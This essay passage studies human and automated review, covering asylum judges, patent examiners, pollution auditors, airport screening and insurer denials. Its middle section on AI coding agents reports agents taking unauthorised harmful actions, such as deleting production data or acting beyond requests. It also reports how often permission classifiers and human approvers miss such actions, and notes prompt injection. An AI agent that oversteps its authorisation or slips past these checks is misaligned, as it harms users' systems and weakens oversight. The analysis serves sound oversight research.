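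The change of judges is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the asylum grant rate to 5.5%. It is much more likely that the judges who stayed also became stricter. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 financial year, 322 had served before Trump took office. If those 322 had still granted 32% of cases and everyone appointed since had refused every applicant, the overall rate would be about 14%, assuming equal caseloads. The judges who left probably granted asylum more often than those who stayed, which would lower the figure further. But turnover alone would produce a rate of 5.5% only if the departed judges had granted about 63% of cases, twice the earlier national average of 32%, and their successors had refused everyone.

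TRAC followed 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 financial years. Three-quarters of them refused asylum in a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points, with a median of 28. Firing and hiring can't explain these increases, because TRAC compared the same judges in both years.

However, the comparison with 2021 does not show when these judges changed. The national grant rate had already fallen by about 20 points before Trump took office, so some of the 33-point drop probably happened under Biden. The 130 judges may also be unrepresentative. If the department was more likely to fire judges who kept granting asylum, a larger share of those who remained would have adapted.

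A judge who refuses more asylum claims may also be following stricter law. The Justice Department sets precedents for its own immigration judges, and Attorney General Pam Bondi narrowed one on asylum for victims of domestic violence. After a change like this, fewer applicants qualify, so a judge working with the same skill and diligence will refuse more of the same cases.

The cases may have changed as well. TRAC notes that denial rates also depend on applicants' nationalities, whether they have lawyers and whether the government is detaining them. Judges completed more than 14,000 asylum cases in June 2026, up from 8,800 in November 2025, and the cases a court hurries through may differ from those it would otherwise have heard.

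Fear of being fired may also affect judges' decisions. Ramon Guerra, a New York immigration lawyer, told Schuettler that the firings send "a very chilling message" to the remaining judges, who might worry about their jobs if they do not order enough deportations. This is plausible, but it is a lawyer's view of what judges think, and no judge in these reports admits to refusing someone for that reason. A better test would compare judges in courts where colleagues had just been fired with judges in courts where nobody had been, over the same months and under the same law.

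The government describes the changes as a repair. In November 2025 the Justice Department began advertising for "Deportation Judges", and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem wrote that recruits would "restore integrity and honor" to the immigration courts, which implies that the earlier judges decided badly.

Among 63 New York judges, one granted asylum or other relief in 96.5% of cases between 2020 and November 2025 and another in 3.9%. If the two saw similar cases, they would have decided at least 92.6% of them differently, so at least one of them must have been wrong in 46% or more of their cases. The gap does not show which judge was wrong. Pushing every judge towards refusal will make their rates more alike, but it will also make the generous judge's correct grants rarer.

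### Work that piles up before the deadline

Targets can also affect when people do their work. Patent examiners must earn a set number of credits every two weeks, and supervisors check the totals again each quarter. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, studied nearly 2 million applications filed between 2001 and 2012. Examiners finished about half of their first reviews on the last day of the two-week period, compared with the 10% expected if they had spread the work evenly over ten working days. These last-day peaks grew towards the end of each quarter.

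Examiners who are generally short of time tend to grant more patents, but when they are rushing to finish a pile of first reviews on the last day, it is safer to reject. A grant is final, whereas the examiner can drop a weak rejection in the next round. The same examiner was about 10 percentage points less likely to grant a patent at the first review if it fell on the last day, a drop of roughly 87%. A manager who took a high rejection rate as a sign of care would have mistaken these rushed reviews for careful ones.

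Examiners mostly corrected their rushed first decisions later. Applications with a last-day first review were only 1.8 percentage points less likely to become patents. The resulting patents were about as likely as others to win approval from both the European and Japanese offices, with a difference of 0.6 points. The main harm was delay, since a rushed first review added about 50 days to the examination. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that such delays could account for up to 17% of the growth in the office's backlog.

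Examiners might instead have saved the doubtful applications for last, so the extra rejections were not necessarily hasty. Frakes and Wasserman tested their explanation using the office's home-working programme, which examiners joined at different times. After examiners began working from home, the share of first reviews they finished on the last day rose by 7 percentage points, and the gap in first-round grants between last-day and other reviews widened. This fits the idea that people put off work more when nobody is watching, though the rise in last-day reviews faded after several years.

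Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, accept that sorting of this kind may explain some of the pattern. They then study what happened when the office changed the incentive. From 2011, 20% of an examiner's overall rating depended on the average number of days they took to complete a review. Examiners who met the targets could earn a quarterly bonus of 0.25% to 0.75% of salary, with up to 1% more if they did so for four quarters.

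The share of first reviews finished on the last day soon fell by about half, and the difference in grant rates between last-day reviews and others almost disappeared. To estimate the wider effects, Frakes and Wasserman compared the most senior examiners, who sign off their own work and so control when they get credit for it, with junior examiners, who must wait for a supervisor to sign off. Examination became faster, and they found no increase in wrong grants or wrong rejections.

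Frakes and Wasserman judged correctness by whether the European office agreed, so the result covers only inventions whose owners also applied there. The US patent office had also revised its random quality checks in October 2010. They think those checks probably did not cause the change, because the checks do not affect individual examiners' ratings and the timing fits less well. The evidence suggests that a small change in what the office rewarded removed a bad habit without making decisions worse, but it does not show that examiners searched harder.

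### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

Unlike the studies above, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) randomly assigned reviewers to different incentives. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential for pollution must have an annual environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. Reporting a reading within the legal limit is the equivalent of approval.

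The plants chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing customers. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

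- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they linked pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

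Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the same colleges check a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. These back-checks measure the base rate, which is unknown for most reviewers, so the bound on the catch rate (s ≤ R/b) can be applied directly. In the table, the back-checks are taken to be correct, and in the last row, every violation an auditor reported is also taken to be real.

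| Share of pollution readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

Under the old system, auditors wrongly passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will sometimes be higher than an honest checker's and sometimes lower. For particulates, tiny airborne particles that harm health, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors seem to have picked figures that were low enough to pass and ordinary enough not to attract attention.

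Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new system. Lack of skill therefore does not explain the false passes, and the difference cannot be due to better auditors joining the new scheme.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because back-checks would do little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of the tests. There is some separate evidence that accuracy pay mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped when accuracy pay began. But it began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this is a comparison of two periods and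 not an experimental result.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

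## People who approve the actions of AI systems

A developer who uses an AI coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code also reviews its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the program by default asked before every file write and shell command, which is a typed instruction to the operating system. The developer can approve a command, refuse it, or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. A bad case is a command that the developer would not want to run, such as one that deletes the wrong files or publishes private code.

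### What a 97% approval rate suggests

Claude Code users approved 97% of the commands they were asked to review, up from the 93% that Anthropic had first reported. Anthropic took the 97% rate as a sign of reflexive clicking. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work, and Anthropic saw the contrast as further evidence that people look at commands less closely than plans.

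But evidence from a rival product suggests that far fewer than 3% of commands deserve refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer judges only requests to act outside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can work freely. It approved about 99% of these requests in use at OpenAI, but denied 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. If it caught the same share of bad requests in real work, at most about 1.1% of the requests were bad.

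If Claude Code's prompts contain a similar share of bad commands, at least three in five of its users' refusals are of harmless commands. A developer may refuse a harmless command because they want a different tool or have changed their mind about the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and recommended that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach.

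Rejecting a plan is even more likely to express a preference. A plan is written in ordinary language, the developer has nothing to do but read it, and rejecting it is a way to ask for a better one. The 39% rejection rate shows that users will push back on Claude when they have an opinion, but not that they should refuse commands as often.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands that they disliked. The mix of prompts has also changed, because many users have turned off some or all of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% excludes commands that run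 without a prompt, so it leaves out developers who approve everything in advance.

A developer who approves everything automatically may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which an approval rate does not measure.

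### One dangerous command each

To find out what people catch, Anthropic ran a coding study with planted cases. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run anything harmful.

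Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which a classifier (a language model that judges each proposed action) replaces the human reviewer. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

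| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. The table also shows that adding a tester as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they also missed most of the commands that got past it.

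Anthropic chose the commands and published these results in the post that announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It did not report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that the classifier always misjudged could account for all 116 misses, and the 89% would be much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests. The classifier may also do better on "clearly dangerous" commands than on the doubtful ones that developers meet in practice.

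The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and people have little reason to refuse a deletion on a machine they know holds nothing valuable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and a test environment matters less than either. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. Developers would probably refuse more than 13.6% of such commands on their own systems, though a rate close to 89% is hard to believe.

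Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one, so some testers were reading the commands. If they refused 14%, about the same rate as for dangerous commands, their refusals did not distinguish between the two.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The difference among testers looks like habituation, in which people stop noticing a warning that has always turned out to be harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start or had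 longer tasks. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. The parole studies had a similar problem with the order of cases, and randomization is the solution here too.

The programmer Simon Willison thinks auto mode is a better solution than constant prompts, but he pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads.

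### Safe commands wrongly blocked

Anthropic's August post does not report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the same sessions. The comparison is incomplete without that rate, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this study.

In the first report on auto mode, Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at the company. The first stage is fast and strict. Used alone, it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted. The second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags. Adding it cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, and said that for a developer who reads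 every prompt carefully, auto mode was "arguably a regression".

The 0.4% and the 89% come from different versions of the classifier, tested on different commands. Anthropic changed the classifier several times between the two reports to make it catch more, and the changes may also have made it block safe commands more often.

An independent test found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 software maintenance tasks with loosely worded requests, such as one to delete old files for a range of projects. Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of the 52 actions the user had authorised (37%) and allowed 13 of the 24 that went beyond the request (54%). In a second set of tasks, built around prompt injection, it blocked about 12% of authorised actions.

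When the researchers replaced the classifier's model with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 to 1, but wrong blocks on the 224 authorised actions in the second set of tasks rose from 23 to 134. The new model had declined to judge any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. Counting only the misses would have made the change look like a great improvement.

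Most of the errors came from incomplete requests. Of the 143 excessive actions by all three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the missing rule, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of the excessive actions and wrongly blocked 2% of the authorised ones. The agents also proposed no excessive actions in any of the 384 repeated tasks.

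People who approve their own agent's commands have an advantage over a classifier because they know what they meant. A classifier can recognise a command that would destroy a database, but it has to guess whether "clean up the old files" includes a colleague's files. Anthropic found this weakness in most of the misses it examined for its first report, where the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The planted study tested obvious danger, where this advantage matters little.

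### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

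Unlike the planted study, this data comes from real work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and 300 auto mode sessions, 7 of them seriously harmful. The rates would be 6% and 2.3%, even though auto mode had one more seriously harmful session. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

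Users also chose their own mode, so careful teams or simple projects may be concentrated in one group. Half of the users had rules that let some commands through unseen, so "manual approval" doesn't mean that someone approved each command. The comparison may understate how safe auto mode is, because its sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more chances to do harm. Overall, the comparison supports the planted study but adds little certainty.

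The prompts have since become rarer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. The program goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People will then mainly see requests that a classifier has had trouble with, which are a much worse mix than before, so future approval rates will not be comparable with the 97%.

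### Studies in which people catch more

People in other experiments were far more alert than Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 necessary for the tasks and 7 that went beyond them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and compared a plain prompt with screens that provided more information.

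| Reviewers | Bad cases shown | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Bad cases were common in the last two studies, so reviewers had a reason to keep looking for them, and the sessions were short. Yan's figure also depends on what counts as a bad case. Most participants (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants blocked 68% of the excessive actions.

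Yan's other groups suggest that fewer prompts may not make people read more carefully. In one group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred ten to participants, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked 54% of the excessive actions, no better than people who had to answer every prompt. In another group, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

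The organised screen in Hossain and colleagues' study repeated the user's original instruction and showed what the action would do in light of earlier steps, for example that the file about to go to an auditor contained data the user had said not to send. Reviewers who used it became more skilled, with d′ in the bell-curve model rising from about 1.3 to 1.8, and stricter, refusing on less evidence of a problem. Reviewers who saw a plain chronological log of the same facts did nearly as well, with a catch rate of 67.5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

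Reviewers caught more dangerous commands with the organised screen, but their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 with the plain prompt. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and both screens work as well as they did in the study. Reading 1,000 prompts on the organised screen would take about 4.7 hours longer and catch about 0.3 more dangerous commands, or roughly 15 extra hours for each additional catch. Reviewers would also refuse nearly 60 more harmless commands per 1,000. That could be worthwhile for a bank's production system but unreasonable for a hobby project. Some approvals that look reflexive may therefore come from a reasonable judgement about how to use working time.

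### Careful with the code, careless with the commands

Developers who approve an AI's actions without close review can still review its finished work carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. The two kinds of review seem to be separate habits. A developer can read code later and undo it, but a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the project.

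Of the 107 respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do so reliably, they could approve nearly everything and still catch the requests that matter. However, these are self-reports, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that such a habit should stop.

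Eye-tracking evidence depends less on what people say. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes while they reviewed code labelled as AI-written. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the developers looked at the code for longer and changed how they reviewed it, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science more reliable. Three experts judged all 280 runs without knowing how each piece of research had been produced. A run failed if the approved result had a critical defect, and a project leader who stopped a flawed study counted as a success. That fits the purpose of oversight, but a leader who approved nothing would never fail, so the failure rate needs to be read together with how much sound work the leaders approved.

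The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) considers people who judge an AI that they know is right most of the time, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help once they can see the AI's answer.

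Even a careful reviewer can miss a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains. That paper studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision. A low catch rate can therefore come from the prompt as well as from the reviewer, and telling reviewers to concentrate will not fix a poor prompt.

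### What the law requires of a human reviewer

Data protection law covers decisions about people, such as whom to hire or whose bank account to freeze. A developer who approves a command on their own computer rarely makes such a decision, so the legal tests mostly apply to other reviewers, like recruiters who use software to rank applicants.

The UK rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement", and as significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles have applied since 5 February 2026. They allow significant decisions to be solely automated if safeguards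 are in place, whereas Article 22 generally banned this, with narrow exceptions. A company whose reviewers only rubber-stamp a system's output may therefore be acting lawfully if it offers the safeguards. One safeguard is the chance to ask for a human review. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, stresses that this second reviewer needs enough information and real authority to overturn the system's decision.

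The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* does not count reviewers as meaningfully involved if they apply a system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. The regulator found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed the tools only supported human decisions, but its evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making the decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May with draft guidance, also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

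This test is better than the ICO's 2019 warning against "routinely" applying a recommendation, because a reviewer who weighs every case and agrees with every recommendation can pass it. It is also harder to check, since an approval rate doesn't show whether the reviewer considered each case. The ICO's *Human review* suggests logging what reviewers considered when they overrode a system, testing a sample of decisions, and "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is real.

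Unlike the new UK rules, Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally bars solely automated decisions with serious effects on people. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, and gives people a right to human intervention in most of them. Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act also requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems, which include many recruitment tools, be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the systems' output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this clause into questions for checking compliance, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether the interface helps reduce over-reliance.

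Awareness alone may not change much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after controlling for how much and how long people had used agents. Knowing about incidents is different from knowing about one's own bias, and the survey can't establish cause and effect, but it gives no reason to expect a warning to be enough.

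*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists more practical measures. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and managers can check a sample of the cases in which the two agreed. Managers can also require a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Agreeing would then take as much work as disagreeing, so careless reviewers would have less incentive to agree by default, though they could still paste in the same reason every time.

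## How to audit the overseers of AI systems

Reviewers who have to write a reason for every approval can still approve things they haven't read. To find out whether they would stop a bad action, an auditor needs some actions for which the right decision is known. The auditor can plant such actions in the reviewers' queue or have someone else judge a random sample of past decisions again.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

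Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb. Their ordinary decisions reveal little about how carefully they look, because an officer who approved every bag would be right nearly every time. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too much.

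When an officer flags a fake, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

In the formula R = b·s + (1 − b)·f, planting known bad actions in the queue measures the catch rate s directly, even if nobody knows the base rate b. The rejection rate on ordinary actions then limits the wrongful rejection rate f, because wrongful rejections can't outnumber all rejections. A reviewer who rejects 1% of ordinary actions is wrongly rejecting at most about 1% of the good ones. Anthropic's study of Claude Code worked on the same principle, with one dangerous command per tester.

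### Why reviewers miss what they rarely see

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage images and disease in medical images.

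People who approve an agent's actions are probably at the end of this range where bad requests are rare. The rarity of bad actions may also be one reason Anthropic's testers caught far less than people did in studies where a third to a half of the actions were bad.

The rarity of each kind of threat also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of those items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A developer who regularly sees risky deletions may therefore stay alert to deletions and still miss a rarer threat, such as a command that sends a password to an outside server.

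Some of the extra misses may reflect good judgement. Suppose half of all cases are bad, and a reviewer misses 7% of them and wrongly flags 7% of the good ones. If only 1% of cases were bad and the two mistakes were equally serious, then under the bell-curve model this reviewer should demand much more evidence before rejecting, and would miss about 53% of bad cases. By that standard, a 30% miss rate is not a sign of negligence. But missing a bomb, a tumour or a command that deletes a database is usually more serious than a false alarm.

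Other misses are lapses. Some come from answering too fast, and people catch these when they can correct their last answer. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. In the study, 60 members of the public searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the images, and the researchers measured how often their attention drifted. The participants were not professionals, and developers see dangerous commands far less than 10% of the time.

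*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies for missed rare targets that Wolfe and colleagues tried in the laboratory, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, so the improvement probably came at least partly from searchers becoming more willing to report a target, not only from greater skill. A company that adds a three-second delay to its "approve" button, or has two approvers work together, is trying a remedy that has already failed once in another setting.

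The same study cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The tests differed in difficulty, so rarity alone can't explain these rates.

### Writing a test that reviewers don't recognise

Planted cases make bad actions more common, which can change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. Suppose one action in 1,000 is bad, and for a week an auditor plants one bad action in every 100. Reviewers then see eleven times as many bad actions as usual, so the audit may not show how carefully they work in a normal week.

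If the auditor plants cases as rarely as real ones occur, it takes 100,000 actions to place 100 of them. A reviewer who answers 12,000 requests a year would get about 12. If that reviewer caught 10, the true catch rate could be from 52% to 98%. An auditor who plants cases this rarely can therefore assess a team, but not an individual reviewer within a reasonable time.

Airports instead plant fake threats all the time, so the extra alertness becomes part of the job and is no longer a distortion. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which planted targets helped people find rare ones, and suggests that the airport system might directly improve detection in addition to training and monitoring officers. However, the game data are a reason to vary what is planted. If reviewers look hardest for whatever they have seen recently, planting mostly deletions will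 train them to watch for deletions.

Realistic test items are hard to make, even after years of practice. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images, the screeners judged that 24% had visible artifacts, flaws left by inserting one image into another. They also warned about unrealistic scenarios. A screener who learns what the flaws look like can score well without getting any better at finding weapons. If reviewers recognised a quarter of the planted items as fakes and caught all of those, but caught only 60% of the rest, they would score 70%.

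Reviewers can recognize a planted command if it names a folder that the project doesn't have, has nothing to do with the task, or is written in a style that the agent never uses. They can also recognize a reused one if colleagues have told them about it. An auditor can test for this by mixing planted commands with real bad ones from past incidents and asking experienced reviewers to pick out the plants. If they do better than chance, the plants are recognizable. A much higher catch rate on old plants than on newly written ones also suggests that reviewers are recognizing the old ones.

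Immediate feedback makes leaks worse because reviewers learn what tests look like each time one is revealed. Airports accept this because they also want to train their officers. An auditor who mainly wants to measure performance should delay the feedback or retire each case after using it.

Reviewers can know that unannounced tests happen, as airport officers do, as long as they can't tell when. If they knew which week to expect one, the audit would measure how they behave when they are on guard. The auditor also has to make sure that a planted command does nothing if a reviewer approves it. The program must intercept the command before it reaches the computer, and on a live system a fault in the interception would cause the accident that the test was imitating.

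A good test bank also contains harmless actions that look dangerous. A reviewer who refuses every request containing the word "delete" will catch every harmful deletion the auditor plants, but will also refuse the harmless ones. Suppose an agent asks to delete a temporary folder that it created, and later asks to delete a folder of the same name that belongs to a colleague. Only a reviewer who reads both requests will reliably approve the first and refuse the second. An auditor who plants 100 of each kind can measure the catch rate and the false rejection rate on cases of similar difficulty, and so separate skill from strictness.

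### A second reviewer who doesn't know the verdict

Planted cases test only for the dangers that the auditor thought of. To find other mistakes, the auditor can draw real decisions at random, remove the verdicts and pass the cases to a second reviewer. A third person settles the disagreements.

The audit has to hide the first reviewer's verdicts from the second reviewer because agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. Suppose a second reviewer working alone would catch 70% of the bad approvals, but goes along with the first reviewer on half of those after seeing the word "approved". The audit then catches only 35%, and the first reviewer appears to have made half as many bad approvals as an independent check would have shown.

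An audit sample must include rejections as well as approvals. The US patent office's quality unit mostly rechecked reviews that had found a fault. An auditor who checked only approvals would make the opposite mistake and miss reviewers who block useful work.

Second reviewers also need a rule about what they may look at. Their disagreements measure the first reviewer's judgement if they see only what that reviewer saw. Second reviewers who can also open files and run tests will find dangers that weren't visible in the prompt. An auditor can use both methods and compare the results. If one second reviewer approves `python3 setup.py` from the prompt alone and another rejects it after opening the file, the company should fix the prompt before it retrains anyone.

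The third person matters most when bad cases are rare. A second reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of good actions will raise about six false objections in a sample of 300, probably outnumbering the real mistakes. If these objections were reported as errors, a careful first reviewer would look careless.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

In many US states, a company doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it for medical reasons. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

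*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, from Becker's Payer Issues, reports that Cigna's system let doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file. It quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". The default was to reject, so anyone who saw only the rejection rate might have thought these doctors were strict.

Cigna said it created the system to speed up the approval of claims for certain routine screenings, according to a later ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a doctor had to sign the denials. The 1.2-second reviews don't prove that the denials were wrong either, because the software may have applied Cigna's policy correctly in most cases while the doctors only added their signatures. Finding out how many claims should have been paid would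 require re-examining a sample of the 300,000.

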